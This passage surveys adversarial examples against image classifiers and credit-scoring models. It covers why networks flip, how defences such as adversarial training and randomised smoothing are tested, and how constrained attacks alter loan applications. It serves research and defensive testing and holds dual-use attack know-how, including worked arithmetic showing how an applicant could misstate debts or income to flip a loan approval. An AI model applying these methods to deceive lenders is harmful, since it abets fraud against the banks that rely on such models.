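They report that their attacks succeeded on 100% of images, even against networks with a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In what they call an extreme example, they made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. This changes each value by at most one level, the same limit as in the calculation with 150,528 values.

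### Are networks too linear?

The attacks show that flips exist, but not why a network that is right about nearly every ordinary picture is wrong about others so close to each one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, much as the rational numbers lie between all the other numbers. An ordinary test picture would almost never land in a pocket, but there would always be one nearby.

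Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite. Designers build networks from parts that behave mostly linearly because such networks are easier to train, and that linearity is enough for small changes to add up. As evidence, Goodfellow's team changed an image of a digit steadily in the gradient sign direction and plotted the network's scores. The scores formed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer held over a wide range, which scattered pockets would not produce. Carlini and Wagner later found something similar on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Along the straight path from an image to its altered version, the wrong label's raw score was nearly linear, with a correlation above 0.9.

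The main objection to the linear explanation comes from a more exact measurement. Many networks consist of a very large number of linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by calculating exactly where a straight path through the space of images crosses from one piece to the next. The two images lay on different pieces, and paths in the gradient sign direction were less linear than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. Mądry and colleagues also found flips that went partly against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the network's score were purely linear.

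These measurements conflict less than the word "falsifies" suggests. A path can cross many short pieces with slightly different slopes and still be close to a straight line overall. Small effects can add up to a large one as long as they mostly act in the same direction. The objection rules out only a network that is exactly linear around each image.

Linearity doesn't explain where the weights come from, which is a more serious gap. A linear score would be stable if the absolute values of its weights had a small sum, so something in training must favour weights that make the network vulnerable to small changes in the image.

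### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the exposed weights are there because they help the network to be accurate. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With the two possible labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

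average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change within the budget:

average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if it predicts the label of ordinary pictures but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label by changing the image slightly. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

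A small example shows how this leads to large weights. Suppose there are two independent inputs. The first averages +1 in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is equally informative but on a smaller scale. The most accurate rule is the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, which multiplies the second input by ten to make up for its smaller scale. This rule is right about 92% of the time. A typical member of the first category scores 2, but an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.2 can shift the score by 0.2 × (1 + 10) = 2.2 and flip the answer. A rule that used only the first input would withstand any change below 1 for the typical member, but would be right only 84% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data, in which vulnerability comes from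 a mismatch between the scale on which the data vary and the scale used to measure the attacker's changes. They also describe data on which a rule could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

Their best-known experiment tests the idea on real pictures. They chose a wrong label for each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored it under that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a fresh network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

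The second network learned something useful from the adversarial changes, so they were not just meaningless glitches in the first. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the wrong labels at random, the second network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories and 95.3% for normal training. In another version, they picked the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. The network then scored 43.7%, which is lower but more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would call every ordinary dog a cat and score close to zero. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

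In a reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only what an attack-resistant network responds to, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. It was accurate and considerably more robust than usual. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the data can make a network fragile or fairly stable even when the training method stays the same.

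One possible flaw is that the alterations carry faint traces of the new label's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found some such leakage in the random-label version, but only enough to explain a small amount of accuracy. Leakage also can't easily explain the result of the fixed-rule version, in which the visible features would lead the network to wrong answers.

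It's less clear what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of objects that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to strange patterns unrelated to the object. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to calling these patterns features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, which is harder than classifying the pictures in one data set.

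Such features don't account for every flip. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that other causes may exist, and cite adversarial examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls flips of this kind "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Both kinds of flip therefore exist. The relabelling experiment shows that an accurate network can be fragile because of something it has correctly learned, but it can't measure what share of flips belongs to each kind.

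### Does high dimension make flips unavoidable?

Another family of explanations relies on geometry alone. In a space with many dimensions, a region can be small in volume and still be close to almost everything. On a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in an MNIST digit), a classical theorem implies that any region covering 1% of the surface lies within about 0.083 of at least half the points on it. In 150,528 dimensions, the distance falls to about 0.006. If pictures were spread evenly over such a sphere and a classifier mislabeled 1% of them, most of the others would be very close to a mislabeled one, however well the classifier was designed.

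DeepFool's measurements fit this pattern, but differences in the networks' accuracy could also help explain them. The average change needed to flip an answer was 11% to 20% of the length of the image on MNIST, 2.3% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and under 0.3% on ImageNet, where the images are largest. But the networks also misclassified 31% to 43% of the unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with under 2% of the MNIST digits. A classifier that is often wrong is likely to make mistakes on images close to the original, however many pixels they have.

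The weak point of the argument is that real photographs do not spread evenly over a sphere. Copying each pixel four times quadruples the number of dimensions without bringing the boundary any closer, relative to the length of the image. The rebuilt training sets of Ilyas and colleagues are stronger evidence against the argument, because their images had as many pixels as the originals, yet networks trained on them were much more robust. High dimension allows many small changes to add up, but it doesn't make a fragile classifier inevitable.

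### Why one flip fools several networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another that the attacker has never seen. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, then made minimal flips for one of the first pair:

| Network that receives the altered digits | Errors at the original size (about 0.06) | Errors when enlarged to 0.1 |
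|---|---|---|
| The network under attack | 100% | 100% |
| Different shape, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% |
| Same shape, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% |

At the original size, few of the changes that flipped one network's answer also flipped the answer of the network trained on the other half of the training data. A minimal change goes only just past the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes, many more crossed both boundaries. Random noise of either size caused errors of under 3%.

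Averaging several networks doesn't remove the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and combined their answers. An attack aimed at only one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9% at a budget of 0.25, compared with 91.1% for an attack on all twelve.

Their explanation is that networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features, and their evidence is more direct. They trained networks of five designs on the relabelled pictures made with a single original network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, from which a new network learns nothing, do not transfer. The two explanations overlap a good deal,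 since similar networks would give similar weights to the same useful patterns.

Transfer makes attacks more practical. Carlini and Wagner point to earlier work in which an attacker queries a hidden model, trains a substitute to imitate its answers, and uses the substitute's gradients to find changes that flip the original's answers. Transfer also shows that models can be "consistent" in the sense of agreeing with each other but not in the sense of local stability. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread the same altered digit, Goodfellow and colleagues found that they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Two banks with similar models could likewise make the same mistake about the same altered file.

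Carlini and Wagner cite experiments by Alexey Kurakin and co-authors in which some adversarial images still fooled a network after being printed and photographed. A camera alters an image far more than rounding does, so the smallest adversarial changes probably stop working once the image is photographed. An attacker who wants to print a picture needs a larger change that moves the image well past the boundary, and people can notice a larger change more easily.

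## Have defences made image classifiers stable?

The defence that has held up best puts the attack inside the training. Adversarial training means training a network on inputs altered to mislead it, so that it learns to resist such alterations. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst change within the budget:

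minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the trainer solves the minimisation outside them. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of how researchers test robustness, Talluri (2026) credits this formulation to Mądry and colleagues.

### One step of adversarial training

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer runs an attack instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, with ten steps of PGD per picture, each of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. The computer holds the weights fixed while it attacks each picture in a labelled batch. Suppose the network gave a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat" before the attack and gives it 20% afterwards. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability,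 has risen from 0.11 to 1.61. The computer then calculates how the loss on the altered picture depends on each weight, still counting "cat" as the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The next batch needs fresh attacks because the weights have changed and the old alterations may no longer be the worst ones. With ten attack steps and one weight adjustment, each update takes eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

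In the earlier example with two inputs, the most accurate rule on ordinary cases, the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, is right in only 44% of cases when an attacker can move each input by 0.2. That shift is twice the second input's average, so any weight on the second input helps the attacker more than the classifier. The best linear rule against this attacker ignores that input. It is right in 79% of cases under attack, but is less accurate than the first rule on ordinary cases. A network that learns to resist attacks may likewise have to give up useful patterns.

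Longer training doesn't necessarily make a classifier more robust. In the runs that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes, accuracy on test images altered by an attack peaked just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked just as good when first published. A defence can make the gradient uninformative, so that attacks relying on it fail, without moving the decision boundary any further from the pictures.

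Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the calculated effect of a tiny increase is zero. PGD uses the sign of that effect to change the pixel, so it changes nothing, and the tester records the picture as robust. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 can raise the 100 to 108, which the network rounds to 112, so the rounding turns a change of 8 into a change of 16.

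An attacker who knows about the rounding can bypass it by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step left each value unchanged. Rounding does roughly that over a wider range, and the resulting gradient gives PGD a direction to follow. If a defence alters pictures at random before classifying them, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Attacks fitted to a particular defence are called adaptive. Talluri recounts that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner catalogued the ways defences hide gradients and broke seven defences from a single conference.

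The same mistake has recurred in more elaborate forms. In diffusion purification, an image generator adds noise to a picture and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. Talluri reports that Kassis and co-authors showed in 2025 that earlier tests had calculated the gradients through the generator incorrectly and had tried too few random draws. Once both errors were corrected, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several purified copies. Adversarial training can have problems too. TRADES, a well-established variant that separately penalises changes in the network's output under attack, can hide gradients under some training settings.

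One sign of a hidden gradient is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows more about the model and should do at least as well, so a worse result means the gradient was misleading.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and their results depend on who carries them out. In 2020 Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the overall size of the network's scores, because very large scores can flatten the ordinary loss. The third attack searches for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that needs only the scores. A picture counts as robust if all four fail. Talluri reports that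 Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its common test. A version from late 2020 lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 87.14% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 44.04% under attack, where the attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Four published defences scored below 2% under attack, including one at exactly zero, although all four classified between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly.

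A fixed set of attacks can't test every defence well, so the RobustBench benchmark restricts entry to keep out models that make gradient attacks fail without being more robust. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

MeanSparse shows why defences need to be tested with adaptive attacks. This add-on, which filters the internal signals of an adversarially trained network, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack then reduced that accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the same network's score without the add-on, and RobustBench now ranks the MeanSparse version second. *VanillaBench* still lists 75.28% because it uses only AutoAttack scores. Its 87.28% for the best model under the Euclidean budget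 also comes from a network with MeanSparse, so that figure may be too high as well.

The evidence is mixed on how close AutoAttack comes to the true worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that BETA, an attack derived differently, matched AutoAttack. But Talluri cites another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### How stable are the best networks?

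In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's ranking had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. This means it classifies about 94 of every 100 ordinary test pictures correctly, and an attacker can overturn about 20 of those answers. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June, and according to *VanillaBench*, the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

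*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* claims a higher figure, 76.63% at the same budget, for a network built from units that behave like coupled oscillators. Because the network starts from a random state each time, the researchers attacked it with a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 random draws. They acknowledge that the result isn't directly comparable with RobustBench's. They also ran black-box and transfer attacks to look for hidden gradients, which is more testing than many earlier defences received. However, the robustness falls sharply when they change the dimension of the oscillators from two to four. The history of randomised defences is also a good reason to wait for outside researchers to attack the network.

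Networks for full-sized photographs are less stable even at half that budget. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) mainly compare networks with human viewers, but their paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, also gives figures for four strong ImageNet models at 4/255. The last column is calculated from the clean and AutoAttack figures.

| Network | Clean accuracy | After 100 steps of PGD | After AutoAttack | Overturned, per 100 correct answers |
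|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24 |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22 |

All the figures come from the same 1,000 photographs. Swin-L labelled 797 of them correctly, and AutoAttack overturned 174 of those answers (22%), leaving 623. With a sample this size, each robust accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. The table also shows that testing with PGD alone makes ResNet-101 look more than four points more robust than it is.

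Reznik and colleagues took their wider set of models from RobustBench's ranking as it stood in February 2025. The ImageNet leader in *VanillaBench*'s 2026 comparison is hardly different. It is the same kind of Swin-L network with MeanSparse added, and scores 62.12%. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a newer result from outside the ranking, 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That is a nine-point improvement if they used the usual budget of 4/255, but a smaller budget would make the figure easier to reach.

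### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Papers on defences usually report a network's accuracy on unaltered images without giving the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network for comparison. *VanillaBench* compares each of 186 models from RobustBench with the best standard classifier for the same data, and with a standard network of the same design.

| Test | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Points below the best standard model | Points below the same design (exact matches only) |
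|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Defended models lose the most accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories. This is true whether they are compared with the best standard model or with a standard model of the same design. The first comparison overstates the loss caused by the defence, because the best standard models often have better designs. The second is fairer, but on ImageNet it probably understates the loss, because *VanillaBench* deliberately took its baselines from an older training recipe than the best available.

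The strongest defended models now lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures than earlier ones did. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 8/255 are about six percentage points less accurate on these pictures than the best standard model, which reaches 99.5%. But the top-ranked network still gets 6.3% of them wrong, roughly thirteen times as many as the best standard model.

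Whether a defended network is worth its extra errors on unaltered pictures depends on how often someone attacks. Undefended networks typically get every attacked picture wrong. If the best standard model does too, and all mistakes are equally bad, the top-ranked defended network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. For an organisation that expects almost no attacks, the defended network would be more stable but would add a large number of ordinary errors.

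### A guarantee by majority vote

A robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound instead. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the label that f most often gives to x + η

Here η is random noise, drawn separately for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half. Then g returns the same label for every altered picture x + δ with

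‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies get the label "cat", Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius is 1.16. No attack of that Euclidean length or less can change the label g assigns.

This is because moving a picture also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. The winning share falls furthest if all the copies with other labels lie on the side towards which the picture moves. Even then, however f works inside, the share can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the proportion of the normal distribution below a given point. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the copies labelled "cat", and the share can't fall to one half until the change reaches 1.16.

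In practice the computer estimates p from a large sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so the guarantee holds with a stated high confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee covers only g's stability, so the label can still be wrong, and f on its own may be as fragile as before. Smoothing also weakens repeatability, which an ordinary frozen classifier has with little extra effort. If the vote is close, two runs with different noise can produce different answers unless the procedure returns no answer.

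Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a guarantee that extends to at least a given radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at a radius of 1.25 on MNIST, compared with 89.8% for the best earlier method. Its method uses an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, and trains the classifier on the cases where the generator's misjudgements of the noise do the most harm. If an attacker spreads a change of length 1.25 evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, each pixel moves by about 0.045. Szegedy and colleagues fooled an undefended network on every test digit with changes that averaged 0.065 by the same measure, so the guarantee covers changes about two-thirds as long.

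Photographs are harder to certify than handwritten digits. To cover every change allowed by a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be 1.74, and for 4/255 on an ImageNet photograph it would have to be about 6.1. Even with σ = 2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reaching 6.1 would require f to give the same label to about 99.9% of copies in which noise swamps the picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0 on ImageNet and runs its certification on a sample of 250 photographs. When its system took five votes instead of one, certified accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell, apparently because voting mostly strengthens the majority on pictures that were already easy.

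Other certification methods prove stability by checking the network's own calculations. These guarantees are only as reliable as the software that produces them, and Talluri cites a test that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Can more data and computing close the gap?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily for several years. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that it rose from 44% to 71% over six years. They also noted that the best models were often very large ones that industrial laboratories had trained at great expense. They found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

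*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* carried this further by varying the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic pictures. It found that earlier record-holders had used computation inefficiently. A better balance beat the previous best with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. The largest of the new networks, trained with 300 million synthetic pictures, reached about 74%. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, training on this scale with pictures 32 pixels wide takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

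The same study predicts that robust accuracy will keep rising slowly and then level off near 90%, and concludes that scaling alone is an impractical way to get far beyond 74%. This forecast deserves some caution because it extends far past the measured results, and it applies only to current training methods. No new model has taken the lead on CIFAR-10 since 2024, which fits the forecast but could also mean that researchers have lost interest in the test.

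In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the huge synthetic training sets inflate scores because they contain pictures very similar to the test pictures. If so, part of the climb to 74% would come from that similarity and would not carry over to new pictures.

Scaling has worked better on ImageNet so far. Wu and colleagues credit synthetic data and larger models for their 71.54%, although they also had to suppress swings in the training loss that led to overfitting. Results for certified models are mixed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that the estimated performance of randomised smoothing improved greatly with more data. For networks designed to limit how fast their output can change, the gains from more data eventually shrank unless the networks were also made larger.

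### Is a pixel budget the right target?

Some attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels, which explains the forecast of a ceiling near 90%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled its best network, and estimated that people would level off near 90% too. If an attacker has blurred a small, indistinct cat until it looks like a dog, a classifier should not keep calling it a cat. A perfect score at 8/255 would require it to do so, and is therefore the wrong goal.

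The opposite complaint is that the budget leaves out too much. Graffiti on a Stop sign changes a few patches by a large amount, and tilting a camera moves every pixel. Talluri describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and co-authors tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result would be less alarming if the strongest attacks destroyed the pictures, since any classifier would then fail. Reznik and colleagues argue more generally that adversarial training constrains a network only close to natural pictures and gives no direct guidance on where the category boundaries should run elsewhere. Defended credit models face a further difficulty because their fields hold different kinds of data, such as dollar amounts and loan purposes.

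RobustBench responded to such doubts in 2020 by listing other uses for this kind of robustness, including making networks easier to interpret, helping them adapt to new tasks, and helping them resist some changes that were absent from their training. The benchmark covered pixel budgets first because researchers had studied them most, with other kinds of change to be added later.

The budget is easier to defend as a minimum requirement. If a classifier changes its answer when no pixel has moved by more than 3% and the picture still shows the same thing, it lacks local stability on almost any reading of the term. Pictures that no longer show the same thing explain only part of the failures. That small study estimates that people would get about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures right. The best network gets 74%, so by that estimate there are about 16 pictures in every 100 that people would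 get right and the network gets wrong.

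## Can a loan decision be flipped the same way?

Attackers can flip loan decisions too, but they have far fewer inputs to change. Thousands of tiny changes can add up in a picture, whereas a loan application has only a few dozen fields, some of which the applicant cannot control. A flip therefore usually needs larger changes or an applicant who was already close to the cut-off.

Much of the public evidence comes from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender that matched borrowers with individuals who funded their loans. A widely used version of its loan records has 28 fields per loan, compared with 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture.

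### What an attacker may change

Any set of pixel values between the darkest and the brightest level is a possible picture, but most sets of 28 numbers are not a possible loan application. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) sorts the rules that an altered application must obey into four kinds.

Mutability rules determine which fields the attacker can alter. An applicant can misstate an income or choose a different loan purpose, so those fields are mutable, but nobody can alter a past bankruptcy by filling in a form differently. Boundary rules set limits for each field, so an income can't be negative. Type rules specify what sort of value a field holds. Models usually store a category such as loan purpose as a row of yes-or-no columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images might put 0.03 in several of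 those columns, which no real loan could have.

Relation rules require fields to agree with one another. The number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, and a debt-to-income ratio has to match the debts and the income. If the lender's software finds a mismatch, it can reject the application regardless of the model's output. The lender may also calculate fields that the applicant never sees, so someone who changes one number may unknowingly change several.

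Loan applications also have no natural equivalent of a change too small to see. A false income of $80,000 looks as ordinary on a form as a true income of $50,000. Researchers still limit how much an attack can change, usually after rescaling the fields to run from 0 to 1, but here the limit represents effort or the risk of being caught. The size of a change doesn't determine whether anyone will notice the lie.

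### How far an applicant has to move

Suppose a bank estimates each applicant's risk of default, p, by logistic regression, the kind of formula that Ana's bank used, and approves anyone below 20%. One of the inputs is the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments. Its standard deviation among applicants is 8 percentage points, and its coefficient is 0.3 per standard deviation:

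ln( p / (1 − p) ) = contribution of the other fields + 0.3 · (ratio in points / 8)

If an applicant changes only this ratio, the cut needed for approval is

cut in points = (8 / 0.3) · [ ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( 0.20 / 0.80 ) ]

Ben's estimated risk is 21%. The difference in the square brackets is 0.061, so he needs to cut his debt-to-income ratio by about 1.6 points. If he earns $4,000 a month and pays $800 towards debts, his ratio is 20%, and he could bring his estimated risk below the cut-off by leaving out a $66 monthly payment.

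Carla's risk is 35%, so the difference is now 0.767 and she needs to lower her ratio by about 20 points. If her ratio is 30%, she would have to claim roughly three times her real income. If it is 20%, no false statement about it would be enough, because the ratio can't go below zero.

If Carla can alter several fields, she can change each one less. With four mutable fields of equal weight, she could move each by 0.64 standard deviations, or about 5 points for the debt ratio. The relation rules can even help her. If the model uses both income and the debt ratio, one false income improves both fields, and they still agree with each other.

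For logistic regression, anyone with the coefficients can do this calculation by hand, and changing a field by a given amount always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. In a deep network, the same change can have a large effect for some applicants and almost none for others, so an attacker has to search for a change that flips the decision.

### Searching within the rules

The Constrained Adaptive Attack is a search of this kind, and it has become a standard test for credit models. It first turns each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the application obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation:

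| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a must not exceed b | max(0, a − b) |
| a must equal b | \|a − b\| |
| a must be one of a list of values | distance from a to the nearest value on the list |
| two rules must both hold | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller penalty |

An application that claims 12 open accounts and a total of 10 gets a penalty of 2.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe the attack in two stages. The first, CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent:

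xₜ₊₁ = R( Π( xₜ + ηₜ · sign( ∇ₓ[ L(θ, xₜ, y) − Σ penalties ] ) ) )

As in the image attack, L is the model's error and Π keeps the altered application within the budget. Subtracting the penalties steers the search away from impossible applications. R is a repair step that adjusts the result to obey the rules. The step size ηₜ changes with the search's progress.

The second stage, MOEVA, is a genetic search. It keeps a population of altered applications, combines and varies them, and retains those that do best on three goals: flipping the decision, staying close to the original and obeying the rules. It is slower, but it needs only the model's outputs. Maxime Cordy, one of the researchers, explained in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022) that they used it because a gradient attack needs a smooth measure of error to follow,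 while a genetic search can treat obeying the rules directly as one of its goals.

The attacker in such a test knows a lot. Simonetto and colleagues therefore set out ten scenarios, from an attacker who has the model, its training data and the rules to one who doesn't know the rules and has only similar data, which most loan applicants lack.

### A bank's overdraft system

Results on a bank's own system show how much the rules matter. For *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) worked with BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg, which had automated its overdraft decisions. The system had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. It used a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, with 500 trees, and it was right on about 80% of the test cases. Only 16 of its 46 input fields could be changed.

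The researchers first tried an existing attack on tree models, which goes through the trees' questions, trying to change the answers until the forest's decision changes. It flipped the decision in 75% of cases, but none of the altered requests obeyed the bank's rules. A tester who ignored those rules would therefore have reported a serious weakness that no customer could have exploited.

Their own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic search that also tries to make the overdraft as large as possible. It found valid flips for 8.45% of the real overdrafts and produced about 13,000 altered requests in all. The 8.45% is a lower bound, since a better search might find more.

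This percentage is still far below the near-total failure rate of undefended image classifiers. But each flip is more serious than the percentage suggests, because staff re-examine the requests that the model rejects, while approved requests go through automatically. If a customer turns a rejection into an approval, nobody looks at the case until the bank checks whether the loan has been repaid.

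Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the forest on the altered requests, and the same attack failed under similar conditions. That is encouraging, but an adaptive attack might still succeed.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (2021) proposes a defence with no counterpart in images. It adds further rules that a valid input must satisfy, designed to be hard for an attacker's search to handle. The paper reports that this works as well as adversarial retraining. But the protection may depend on the attacker's methods, as it did with defences that hid gradients.

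### Networks, trees and pretrained models

Researchers have more freedom with public data. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is a counterpart to RobustBench for models that use tabular data. Its credit task has about 1.2 million Lending Club records and nine relation rules. Djilani and colleagues used the same task to compare five neural networks with a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

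They also tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, whose developers trained them in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives such a model up to 10,000 past loans with their outcomes as context, and the model uses them to classify a new applicant without further training.

The attack starts only from applications that should be refused. The table gives the percentage of those applications that each model refuses, before and after the full attack. The last two columns give the same figures for defended versions of the models.

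| Model | Unaltered | Attacked | Defended, unaltered | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN (network) | 68.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| VIME (network) | 67.1 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| TabTransformer (network) | 70.2 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 | 52.6 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 67.9 | 10.3 | – | – |
| Random forest (trees) | 64.6 | 27.5 | – | – |
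| TabPFN v2 (foundation) | 59.7 | 9.0 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| TabICL (foundation) | 59.6 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |

Four of the five undefended networks failed almost completely, refusing fewer than 6% of the attacked applications, although their results on unaltered applications were nearly the same as STG's. A bank that chose among these models by ordinary accuracy would not have seen the difference. STG may resist the attack because it learns which fields to ignore, and an attacker gains nothing by changing a field the model doesn't use.

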